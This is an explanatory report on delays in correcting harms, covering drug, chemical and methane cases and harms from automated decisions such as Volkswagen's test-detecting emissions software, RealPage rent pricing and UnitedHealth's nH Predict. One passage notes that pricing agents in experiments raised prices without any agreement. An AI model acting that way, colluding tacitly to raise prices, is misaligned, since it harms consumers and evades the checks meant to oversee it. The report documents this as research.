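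Thalidomide also damaged adults' nerves. Grünenthal had received reports of this since 1959 and argued about them for more than a year while sales continued. The nerve damage was harder to link to the drug than the babies' limb defects, because numbness in the hands and feet has many causes, while most doctors had never seen such defects before.

Rare injuries are much easier to trace than common ones. If a chemical causes 20 cases a year of a disease that otherwise occurs in a city once a decade, doctors will notice. If the city normally has 2,000 cases a year, chance alone moves the number up or down by about 45, and nobody will notice the extra 20.

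The history of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, shows that a few cases can be enough to identify the cause of a rare injury. Ibarreta and Swan tell it in the European Environment Agency's first collection. In 1971 researchers in Boston compared eight young women who had a very rare vaginal cancer with 32 similar women who didn't. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, and none of the other 33 mothers had. If DES had no connection with the cancer, the chance that all seven exposed daughters would be among the eight patients would be about one in 2.3 million. Seven months later, the FDA warned against using the drug in pregnancy. But the cancer had taken about twenty years to appear, and Ibarreta and Swan think doctors might have missed the link if the patients had gone to different hospitals.

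#### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Farman's chapter puts the conventional start of significant damage in the late 1970s, so the warning came before most of the harm. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1977 because it had a "reasonable expectation" of harm. The response elsewhere was weaker. European governments agreed in 1980 to freeze production capacity, but most factories were already running well below capacity.

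In May 1985 Farman and two colleagues reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. NASA's satellites had recorded it too, but the software had marked the low readings as suspect. In September 1987, 28 months after the report, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. The first version was too weak to guarantee that the ozone layer would recover, so negotiators tightened it several times. Rich countries had nearly stopped making CFCs by 1996. Because the gases last for decades, Farman expected atmospheric chlorine to return to its late-1970s level only between 2050 and 2060, and skin cancers to continue after that.

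#### What made them fast

Few producers and good substitutes, the usual explanation, don't account for why harm from CFCs and thalidomide was corrected faster than harm from lead and asbestos. Thirteen groups of companies made about three quarters of the world's CFCs, and a single company had developed thalidomide, but Ethyl also dominated the market for its lead additive, and a few firms controlled much of the asbestos trade. The European Environment Agency concluded in 2013 that such concentration had prolonged the harm from lead and asbestos. Both also had substitutes. Midgley had recommended alcohol as a fuel that didn't knock in 1921, and some American oil refineries were using mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s.

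Who would profit from the substitute seems to matter more. The chemical companies that made CFCs expected to sell the replacements, and Farman writes that they were content to close old factories if the treaty gave them time to earn a return on new ones. Ethyl could not expect similar profits from alcohol, which anyone could distill. Carmakers turned against lead once it threatened their own equipment. Grünenthal had no replacement to sell, but it faced photographs of injured babies and could stop the harm by withdrawing one drug.

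### Doubt and the burden of proof

Some of the doubt in these cases was honest. Factories kept reducing dust during the decades that asbestos diseases took to appear. Evidence of illness therefore always concerned conditions that no longer existed, and manufacturers could say that the problem was over. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Workers were also misled by the healthy pensioners they saw at the company party, because those who were sick or had died weren't there. Smoking made lung cancer harder to trace to asbestos. Smoking raised the risk about tenfold and asbestos about fivefold, but the two together raised it more than fiftyfold, so either could be blamed for an exposed smoker's cancer. With CFCs, the computer models of the early 1980s predicted only small losses of ozone, and measurements at the time agreed.

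Firms manufactured some of the other doubt, and the clearest sign of this is a difference between what a firm said in public and what it knew or had said before. In 1925 Midgley declared that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to stop engine knock, although he had praised alcohol for the same purpose four years earlier. When GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals, Ethyl had the right to approve the reports, and Bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead".

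Le Menestrel and Rode, in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* (2013), reviewed the cases in both collections and found that companies in virtually all of them expected to profit by carrying on. They describe tactics such as paying for studies likely to give favorable results and demanding further research indefinitely. They also warn against simply blaming firms with hindsight, because managers often find it hard to admit to themselves that their product may be harmful.

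In some disputes it is hard to tell which kind of doubt was involved. An industry consultant reanalysed the data on benzene workers, counting from 1940 instead of 1950, and found that the excess of multiple myeloma was no longer statistically significant. Infante objects that the company had removed the records of workers who died at one site during part of the 1940s, so the added years made the job look safer than it was. That is a serious flaw, but the original finding rested on only four deaths, and Infante was defending research he had begun.

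Doubt of either kind delays action only if the regulator has to overcome it. At the 1925 conference, several doctors argued that Ethyl should have to show leaded petrol was safe. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. The doctors then had to prove a harm that would take decades to appear. The Supreme Court's benzene decision put a similar burden on OSHA.

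With thalidomide, the burden of proof was reversed. American law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, so uncertainty delayed the sale instead of the remedy. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, partly because of the reports of nerve damage. The company was still waiting for approval when the birth defects became known. It had given samples to doctors, but fewer than twenty affected American births are on record.

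### Proof or pressure

Asbestos is the best evidence that pressure and enforcement were the main problem. By 1931 Britain had proof of asbestosis and a law against the dust, but it hardly enforced the law. Earlier proof would have led to an earlier law, which inspectors would also have failed to enforce. Benzene is similar. Employers had good evidence of bone-marrow poisoning for half a century before OSHA first tried to impose a limit of 1 ppm, and OSHA then lost another nine years in a dispute that left the existing limit in place.

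The opposing argument is that governments acted quickly once they had proof they couldn't dismiss. Thalidomide left the German market within two weeks of Lenz's warning, and the CFC treaty came 28 months after the report of ozone loss over Antarctica. Farman observes that a plausible theory had brought only limited action in the eleven years before that report. Much of the delay in the slow cases also came before good evidence was public. For leaded petrol, 41 of the 49 years between the workers' deaths and EPA's rule passed before Patterson's paper. For PFOA, 50 of the 64 years between DuPont's first use and the end of the phase-out passed before Bilott wrote to EPA.

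The evidence on lead and PFOA was missing largely because the firms controlled it. DuPont had test results that it didn't share, and Ethyl paid for the only research while the government neglected the studies its own committee had recommended. An independent study in the 1930s might have ended leaded petrol decades earlier, since New York's ban in 1924 suggests that at least some authorities were willing to act. But refiners had no alternative that suited them as well, and carmakers had not yet turned against lead.

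The dominant stage therefore differed among the four slow cases. It was mobilization or enforcement for asbestos and benzene, public detection for PFOA, and attribution for leaded petrol. Better instruments would have helped with PFOA and leaded petrol only if someone other than the manufacturer had used them.

### Hindsight, selection and false alarms

All these intervals depend on which warning counts as the first, and a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find an early one. The European Environment Agency's table for CFCs begins in 1907, with a laboratory experiment on chlorine and ozone. Governments agreed on the treaty eighty years after that experiment, but only thirteen years after the 1974 prediction. Farman thinks even in 1965 a conventional risk assessment would have found no known reason for concern.

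Asbestos was one of four dusty trades under observation the year Deane warned about it, so the warning looks more obvious now than it did then. If officials receive 100 equally weak warnings and ten turn out to be right, someone who later reads only about those ten will wonder how anybody could have ignored them. But the officials had no way to tell those ten from the other 90.

For the collections, the editors also chose well-known hazards that scientists had since learned enough about to judge the response. Harms that people corrected quickly rarely become well known, and harms that nobody ever traced can't be included. The cases can therefore show how delay happens, but they aren't a sound basis for estimating how long it usually lasts.

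The first collection's editors also looked for cases in which governments had restricted something harmless. They invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none convincing. For the second collection, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four: saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease and the swine flu of 1976. About a third were real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Most of the rest either had never led to regulation or involved other dangers that the critics had overlooked.

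Hansen and Tickner counted four false alarms among 88 cases, but that share is not the error rate of precautionary regulation, because the 88 were cases critics had complained about rather than a sample of all precautionary rules. To count a case as a false alarm, they also required at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist, which is hard to reach for any chemical. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than thirty. They also excluded scares that did damage without leading to regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led British parents to leave children unvaccinated.

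The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one from 1918, and one of them died. Past experience suggested that a new strain appearing at the end of one season would return as an epidemic in the next. President Ford's experts unanimously supported vaccinating the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was several times more common among the vaccinated. The government spent over $100 million on the program and paid $83 million in compensation. One advisory committee member had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus reappeared. The committee's minutes show no real discussion of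 the idea, because the officials who considered it during a break thought distributing the doses would take too long once people were falling ill.

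## What happened when only one stage was made faster

Case histories can show that nobody acted for thirty years, but not whether earlier proof would have brought earlier action. A better test is a case in which somebody sped up one stage and left the others roughly as they were. If the remedy then comes sooner, that stage was holding it up. Otherwise, the delay lies elsewhere.

Suppose leaks at a group of gas wells used to go unnoticed for a year and then continue for another year after the operators heard about them. A new sensor now detects leaks within a week. If the leaks now last about a year in total, slow detection caused half the delay. If they still last two years, the operators were waiting for something else, such as a planned shutdown or an order from a regulator.

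The United Nations has been running something close to this test with methane, the main component of natural gas. Methane warms the climate about 80 times as strongly as carbon dioxide over twenty years but breaks down after about a decade, so stopping a large leak has a fairly quick effect. People harmed by warming can't trace it to a particular leak. In 2022 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) introduced the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which uses satellites to look for very large leaks and alerts governments and companies for free. The system became fully operational in 2024.

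### From a plume to an email

The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* describes the procedure. Some satellites cover wide areas in little detail. They show where methane concentrations stay high and detect single plumes of more than 10 tonnes an hour. Others have pixels about 30 meters across and can narrow down the source, sometimes to one facility.

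An AI program scans all new images for possible plumes. At least two specialists independently review each one it flags. They look for clouds, smoke or ground features that could have caused a false detection, and check whether the plume fits the wind direction and the site's history. Analysts then compare the location with ordinary images and databases of oil and gas facilities to work out who runs the site. Finally, UNEP emails an alert with the coordinates, time, estimated emission rate and pictures of the plume.

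The alert usually goes out one to seven days after the satellite detects the plume. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System*, by Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, gives 15 days from the observation as the outer limit. AI makes this possible mainly by handling the volume of data. The system has analyzed more than 1.3 million satellite observations since 2023, and UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that a team of analysts can process 12 to 15 times as much data with AI. Experts still check every detection, so their time limits how much faster the process can get.

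An alert completes public detection and most of attribution. The plume is rarely in doubt, but the operator's name may be wrong because some governments don't have a full list of who runs which wells. The IEA therefore advises officials to confirm the name before they contact the company.

The system does much less for mobilization. The alert goes to the government's nominated contact, called a focal point, if there is one. Otherwise it goes to the country's representative at UNEP, in the hope that they will pass it on. Companies that belong to UNEP's methane reporting partnership also receive alerts about their own sites. After 30 days UNEP publishes the data and whether anyone has replied, which adds some public pressure. But an alert has no legal force, and UNEP (2026) says only that recipients are "encouraged" to investigate and act.

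The IEA has proposed a timetable, also nonbinding, for responding to leak alerts. For the most urgent leaks, a government would register the alert within a day and contact the operator within another day. The operator would have ten days to find the source and repair it or plan a repair, and officials would have 18 more days to check the result and record it. The whole process would take up to 30 days for these leaks and up to 90 for the least urgent ones.

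### Many alerts, few repairs

Slow detection was probably not the main obstacle to stopping lasting methane leaks, since most alerts went unanswered even with a week's notice. UNEP's first count, *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024), reported 15 responses to 1,200 alerts. A year later, S&P Global's *Global response rate to UNEP methane alerts rises to 12%* (2025) reported that the rate had risen from 1 to 12 percent and that UNEP had recorded 25 cases in which operators cut emissions. Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* reports that 19 of the 25 dated from the previous eleven months or so, and six from before then.

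| Date | Alerts since launch | Response rate | Confirmed emission cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,200 | 1% | 6 |
| October 2025 | Over 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | Over 5,000 | 13% | Over 40 |

By November 2026, there had been 46 confirmed cuts in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

Part of the jump from 1 to 12 percent may come from a change in how the rate was calculated. The 2024 figure divides responses by alerts over about two years. New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) explains that the 2025 figure divides the number of leaking sources UNEP heard back about by the number it had sent alerts about, over twelve months. If one site sets off four alerts and its government answers once, the rate is 25 percent by the first method and 100 percent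 by the second. The difference matters because sites often leak repeatedly. By early 2026, UNEP had sent alerts about more than 5,600 plumes from just over 1,500 sources. It had received feedback on more than 170 sources by then, so engagement did increase, but probably less than twelvefold.

UNEP counts a response whenever someone investigates an alert and sends information back, even if they report that nothing has changed. Operators had fully dealt with nearly 25 of the roughly 170 sources with feedback, or about one in seven. The 46 cuts confirmed by November 2026 amount to only about 3 percent of the sources that had received alerts by the spring.

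The confirmed cuts are hard to date, too. UNEP had confirmed 25 by the end of 2025 and 41 by May 2026, but Baker (2026), in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*, reports that only six of these sources stopped emitting in 2026. Most of the increase therefore probably came from UNEP confirming earlier cuts. Alerts also may not have caused every cut. The largest source to stop in 2026 was a flare in Iraq that had released the equivalent of 1.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide since 2023. It stopped because the operators moved gas production to a newer facility, which they might have done without an alert.

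In other cases, the alert does seem to have ended the leak. A leak in Nigeria had gone on for six months, and replacing faulty equipment stopped it in less than two weeks. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades. An operator in Kazakhstan found a leaking valve by looking, listening, smelling and applying soap foam, and quickly repaired it. These leaks had continued because nobody willing to act knew about them, and once somebody did, enforcement took little time.

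#### Who receives the alert

The IEA's comparison of countries suggests that nominating a focal point, a small administrative step, has a large effect on response rates. In countries with a focal point, nearly a third of the sources receive a response. In the 14 countries that have received alerts but have no focal point, the rate is 2 percent, and nine of them have never responded. By early 2026, 24 countries had nominated a focal point.

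The IEA says that nominating a contact has a clear effect on the response rate, but governments that care about methane are more likely both to nominate someone and to answer. It would be better to compare the same countries before and after they nominated a contact, though a government might do so just as it decides to take methane seriously. Still, some alerts may plausibly go unanswered simply because they reach a diplomat who doesn't know which company to call.

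If the overall rate of 12 percent is an average of one third for countries with a contact and 2 percent for countries without one, about two thirds of the sources were in countries without a contact. Giving all of those countries one might raise the overall rate to a third at best, and most sources would still get no response.

A country's response rate can also understate how many leaks its companies repair. Baker reports that the United States received alerts about 350 sources in 2025, more than any other country, and responded on 2 percent of them, while Argentina, Brazil and Mexico responded on all of theirs. But an American company can repair a leak without anyone telling the UN. The United States also has its own Super Emitter Program, which requires operators to investigate large leaks that approved outside observers report to EPA. Comparing repair times under the two systems would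 help show how much difference a legal requirement makes. There may be little time to collect the data, because EPA announced in October 2026 that it would propose rescinding the program, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*.

#### Why so few leaks stop

Mobilization now appears to be the slowest stage for large methane leaks. UNEP's executive director has made a similar point, saying that inaction is now "a choice", since everyone concerned can see the leaks.

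Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues give a less damning explanation. According to the feedback they received, most of the plumes come from short releases that the rules permit, such as planned maintenance and emergency venting. These end by themselves, so there is nothing left to repair when the email arrives. At other sites the operator has made only a temporary fix, or the repair needs so much money and equipment that it will take months or years. UNEP doesn't count either as a full mitigation. In Yemen, for example, the national oil company replaced several leaking valves with the resources it had and started looking for funds to do the rest.

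This explanation relies on what governments and companies say about their own sites, and they have given feedback on only a minority of sources. A company has a reason to describe a leak as a permitted release. A tonne of methane also has the same climate effect whether or not its release was legal. If the rules allow large releases, better satellites won't stop them. Somebody has to change the rules first, which again requires mobilization. The expensive repairs, however, are an enforcement problem, and quicker replies to UNEP would not make them happen much sooner.

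IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) estimates how much extra methane was emitted because of delays in the later stages. If operators had dealt with every leak that MARS detected in 2025 within 30 days of the first alert, the world's oil and gas industry would have emitted about 6 million tonnes less methane, or roughly 7 percent of its total. Most of this reduction must come from leaks that continued for weeks or months after somebody had been told, because short releases would have ended within the 30 days anyway. The estimate is an upper limit, since it assumes that every country complies and that no repair takes longer than a month.

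Cost explains only part of the delay. The IEA calculates that operators could avoid about 30 percent of methane emissions from fossil fuels at no net cost, because the gas they saved would be worth more than the repairs cost. But the company that owns the leaking equipment may not own the gas, and managers may prefer to spend on bigger projects. Import rules could change that. From 2030, the European Union will require imported oil, gas and coal to meet a limit on methane emissions, which will give exporters a commercial reason to fix leaks they can now ignore.

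The European rules may also explain part of the rise in the response rate. Importers have had to provide information about methane controls since May 2025, midway through that rise. During those years, more countries also nominated contacts, and UNEP pressed governments to reply. Detection was already fast in 2024, when almost nobody answered, so the later increase probably reflects these changes in mobilization more than any further gain in detection speed.

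The response rate also doesn't show how long correction takes. Two countries might each answer 12 percent of their alerts, one within a day and the other after eleven months. To measure the time to correction, UNEP would need to publish when each source began to leak, when the alert went out and when the leak stopped. Satellites return to the same sites, so they could supply at least approximate dates for many of them. UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies, which is helping to pay for the system's expansion, have instead set a target of responses to 80 percent of alerts by 2030. A government could meet that target by replying that it had investigated and would take no action for now.

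### Fewer reporters, more informants

MARS sped up detection and attribution, and the scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients did the same for accounting fraud. Other studies look at changes in who can report misconduct or pressure a firm.

Local newspapers notice harm, help to trace it and embarrass the company responsible. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) compares violations at facilities owned by listed American companies in places where a local newspaper had closed with those in places where none had. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent.

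Heese and colleagues found that local economic conditions didn't account for the result, although newspapers tend to close in places in economic decline, where companies might also be cutting corners. The true effect may be larger than they measured, because they could count only violations that regulators caught. If reporters had been alerting regulators, a closure would also have left more violations undiscovered. Penalties rose much more than the number of violations, so the typical violation probably became more serious. It may also have lasted longer before anyone stopped it, but penalties alone can't separate the two explanations. The study shows that outside scrutiny matters, but not at which stage, because a closure weakens detection, attribution and mobilization together.

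Whistleblowers bear more directly on attribution, because an employee can bring documents that a regulator would otherwise spend months trying to get. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared American enforcement cases with and without an employee whistleblower. Regulators began proceedings sooner in the whistleblower cases, and the penalties and prison sentences were heavier. Part of the difference may arise because employees are probably more willing to report a blatant fraud, which would have been easier to prove anyway.

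The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows a better comparison. Under it, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies that similar state laws already covered. Accounting fraud became 12 to 22 percent less likely at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others.

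That measures how often fraud happens, not how long it lasts. If the frauds that remain are the more profitable and better hidden ones, as in Black and colleagues' model, the average time to detection could stay the same or rise even though the law had reduced total harm.

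## Harm from automated decisions already in use

Whistleblowers can report what their colleagues decided, but when software makes or shapes a decision, fewer employees may know why it went against a particular customer. Software can also leave records of what it did, which may help outsiders prove what caused the harm if they can obtain them. The evidence so far comes from collections of reported incidents and a few well-documented cases.

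### What followed 1,060 reported incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines the responses to incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository of harms and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Volunteers compile it, mainly from news reports. The researchers used all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024. They identified ten kinds of response by examining 200 incidents that had led to something more tangible than a statement. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to record which responses had occurred in each incident and who had initiated them, based on the incident's summary and linked articles.

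| Response | Incidents | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.68% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
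| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

The study defines investigations broadly, including companies' examinations of their own products. Of the 357 incidents investigated, regulators and other government bodies investigated 220, news organizations 77 and AI companies 72, with some overlap. Official investigations followed only about one in five of all incidents.

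The figures are also approximate. To check the model, people coded 20 incidents for each kind of response, half with the response and half without. The model was right 87 percent of the time overall, but only 80 percent for investigations and for compensation. It is therefore safer to say that investigations followed about a third of the incidents.

At most 65 of the 357 investigations counted by Xiao and colleagues, or 18 percent, could have led to compensation, and at most 31 percent could have led to a redesign of the system. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often investigations led to either outcome, so these limits assume that every incident that ended in compensation or a redesign was investigated. The real shares are probably lower, since some companies pay or redesign without an investigation.

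All 1,060 incidents in the table had been noticed. A third were investigated, a sixth reached the courts, and victims received compensation in one of every sixteen. An incident doesn't have to pass through every stage, because a company can withdraw a product the day after a newspaper story, with no investigation or lawsuit. Still, most reported incidents seem to stall somewhere between being noticed and being remedied.

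Like the response rate to methane alerts, the funnel doesn't show how long any stage takes. Investigators might examine 34 percent of incidents within a month and never look at the rest, or they might examine every incident eventually but have reached only 34 percent when somebody counted. Working faster would help in the second case, but in the first somebody would have to persuade them to examine the remaining incidents at all.

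Recent incidents also make the record look worse than it may turn out to be. An incident enters AIAAIC as soon as somebody reports it, so one from November 2024 counts as unremedied if nothing had happened within a few weeks. Xiao and colleagues note that few of the lawsuits had been resolved by the time of their study. This bias runs in the opposite direction from the truncation in the lists of withdrawn medicines.

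Press reports distort the shares in both directions. Journalists favor dramatic incidents, and publicity may push companies to respond, so quieter harms probably get less attention than these figures suggest. On the other hand, reporters may never hear of confidential settlements or unannounced fixes. The reports also omit harms that nobody linked to software.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined the AI Incident Database and found that incidents with identifiable responsible parties did not lead to better accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for action followed incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes. The paper also found tentative evidence that organizations received more substantial responses than individuals did. If identifying the responsible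 party generally doesn't improve accountability, many of these incidents stall in mobilization, after attribution.

### Three cases with dates

Measuring how long correction takes requires individual cases. The three below differ in what was hard to establish. Volkswagen's software hid the harm from official tests. Landlords used RealPage's rent-setting software openly, but whether this amounted to collusion was disputed. Patients insured by UnitedHealth knew their coverage had ended, but not what part an algorithm had played in the decision.

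These are famous cases, fought mostly in American courts, so they can't show how long correction usually takes. People were also involved in all of them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, landlords chose to use RealPage's prices, and UnitedHealth maintains that physicians made the decisions.

| Event | Volkswagen, US cars | RealPage | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | 2008, the first sales | Alleged, by October 2018 | Alleged, from July 2019 |
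| First noticing | Before sales, inside the firm; spring 2014, outside | October 2022, in the press | Patients saw refusals at once; March 2023, press reports on the algorithm |
| Accepted proof | 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's admission | None | None |
| Binding demand | Summer 2015, refusal to certify new models; October 2016, settlement | November 2025, federal settlement; October 2026, tenants' settlement | None |
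| Effective remedy | September 2015 for new sales; from 2016 for cars on the road | Not measured | None by late 2026 |

#### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen used software to falsify the measurement that regulators relied on. According to the statement of facts in its 2017 guilty plea, supervisors realized in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well. Engineers then wrote software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

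As in accounting fraud, people inside Volkswagen knew before the harm began. Outsiders had little chance of noticing, since nobody can trace an asthma attack to one model of car. More official tests would also have come back clean, because the cars' software reduced emissions during testing. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions with portable instruments as they drove the cars on ordinary roads. Their results became public in spring 2014, five to six years after the first sales.

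Attribution took about sixteen more months. High emissions on the road can have causes other than cheating, and Volkswagen suggested several. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars in May 2015 and found that their emissions were still too high. California and the EPA then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat the test. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September, and HNonline.sk's *Kauza dieselgate* (2026) dates the start of the scandal to that month.

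Regulators put pressure on Volkswagen before they had proof of the cheating, and the pressure helped them get it. They could withhold certificates for its new diesels without proving what the software did. Volkswagen could not sell the cars without those certificates, so continuing to deny the cheating had become expensive.

Volkswagen stopped selling the affected cars in the United States the same month, but the cars already sold kept polluting. In October 2016, nearly fourteen months after the admission, a court approved a settlement that let owners of most of these cars sell them back or have them repaired. Volkswagen had until June 2019 to buy back or repair at least 85 percent of them. Counting from the first sales, the harm lasted at least eight years for most of the cars and up to about eleven for some.

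Courts have taken even longer to settle who was personally responsible. Volkswagen settled with Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, in 2021, but a court in Celle overturned the settlement in October 2026, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). Stadler was to pay €4.1 million toward the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal*. Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal* describes a new attempt to hold a criminal fraud trial in Germany. These proceedings may compensate the company or punish individuals, but they no longer affect how much the American cars pollute.

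Other carmakers contested similar accusations in Britain for much longer. In July 2026 five of them, including Mercedes and Ford, defeated most of the claims in the first stage of a large lawsuit over alleged defeat devices, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*. The court found some limited breaches, and possible compensation was still under review. Without an admission like Volkswagen's, the ruling came almost eleven years after the American scandal.

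#### RealPage's rent-setting software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Its use was publicly known, but a tenant offered a higher rent couldn't tell whether the software had caused the increase, because the tenant couldn't know what landlords would have charged if they had set rents independently.

Detection therefore depended on someone looking at many landlords at once. In October 2022, an investigation by the news organization ProPublica suggested that the software helped landlords push up rents by drawing on one another's private data. Lawyers reacted within days, and tenants filed a series of class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

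The start of the harm is harder to date. The settlement covers people who rented from landlords using the software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. That starting date probably reflects the four-year limit on federal antitrust claims, counted back from the first lawsuits. The software is older, so if it raised rents, it may have started earlier.

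Attribution was difficult because the landlords didn't have to talk to one another. In an ordinary price-fixing case, prosecutors look for meetings or messages between competitors. Here each landlord had a contract with the same software company, and it was unclear whether those contracts amounted to an agreement among the landlords. In December 2023 a judge let the tenants' case continue but refused to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal, so the tenants would have had to show that it harmed competition. Software that raises prices without any agreement, as pricing agents have done in experiments, would be even harder to challenge under price-fixing law.

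The federal government was slower than the tenants' lawyers. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, 22 months after ProPublica's article. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. In July 2026 the tenants' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced settlements totaling $359.9 million, in which the defendants also agreed to change their business practices. Strupp reports that the court had approved the settlements by mid-October.

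States and cities have continued to settle with individual landlords. In June 2026 LivCor, owned by the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The same month, two landlords in Washington, D.C., agreed to pay $1.4 million and change how they set prices, as Brown (2026) reported in *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*. Two more landlords there settled for a further $9.3 million in September, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

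The settling defendants in the tenants' case deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right, so attribution has no end date, as with settled accounting frauds. The four years from exposure to the tenants' settlement therefore cover both attribution and mobilization. The agreements also don't show that the remedy worked, which would require evidence that rents fell, or rose more slowly, once landlords stopped using one another's data.

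#### UnitedHealth's algorithm for ending care

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the American government's health insurance for older people. These plans cover care after a serious illness or injury, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a program that estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients. UnitedHealth says it started using the program on 1 July 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

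Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in spring 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The family knew of the refusal at once, but a letter ending coverage doesn't show whether a physician or a program chose the date.

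The health news site STAT reported on the nH Predict algorithm in March 2023, and patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November. They alleged that the company used the algorithm in place of physicians and required employees to follow it. UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict only supports care planning and that qualified physicians decide on coverage, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

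The best-known figure in the case, a 90 percent error rate for nH Predict, is misleading. Potter explains that it comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed refusals were overturned but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nobody reviewing the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal to avoid an independent review that could lower its plan's quality rating.

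Refusal rates are better evidence that something changed, but they don't show how much of the change was due to the algorithm. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests for this kind of care in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*). The company was automating several parts of the process at the time, and it had been using nH Predict since 2019, so none of these figures predates the algorithm. UnitedHealthcare said the report mischaracterized its practices.

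Appeals may have delayed attribution by correcting refusals one at a time. Medicare patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got close to the end of the appeals process. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge let the case proceed, reasoning that such a practice would make it virtually impossible to reach a court. The judge had to treat the allegations as true at that stage.

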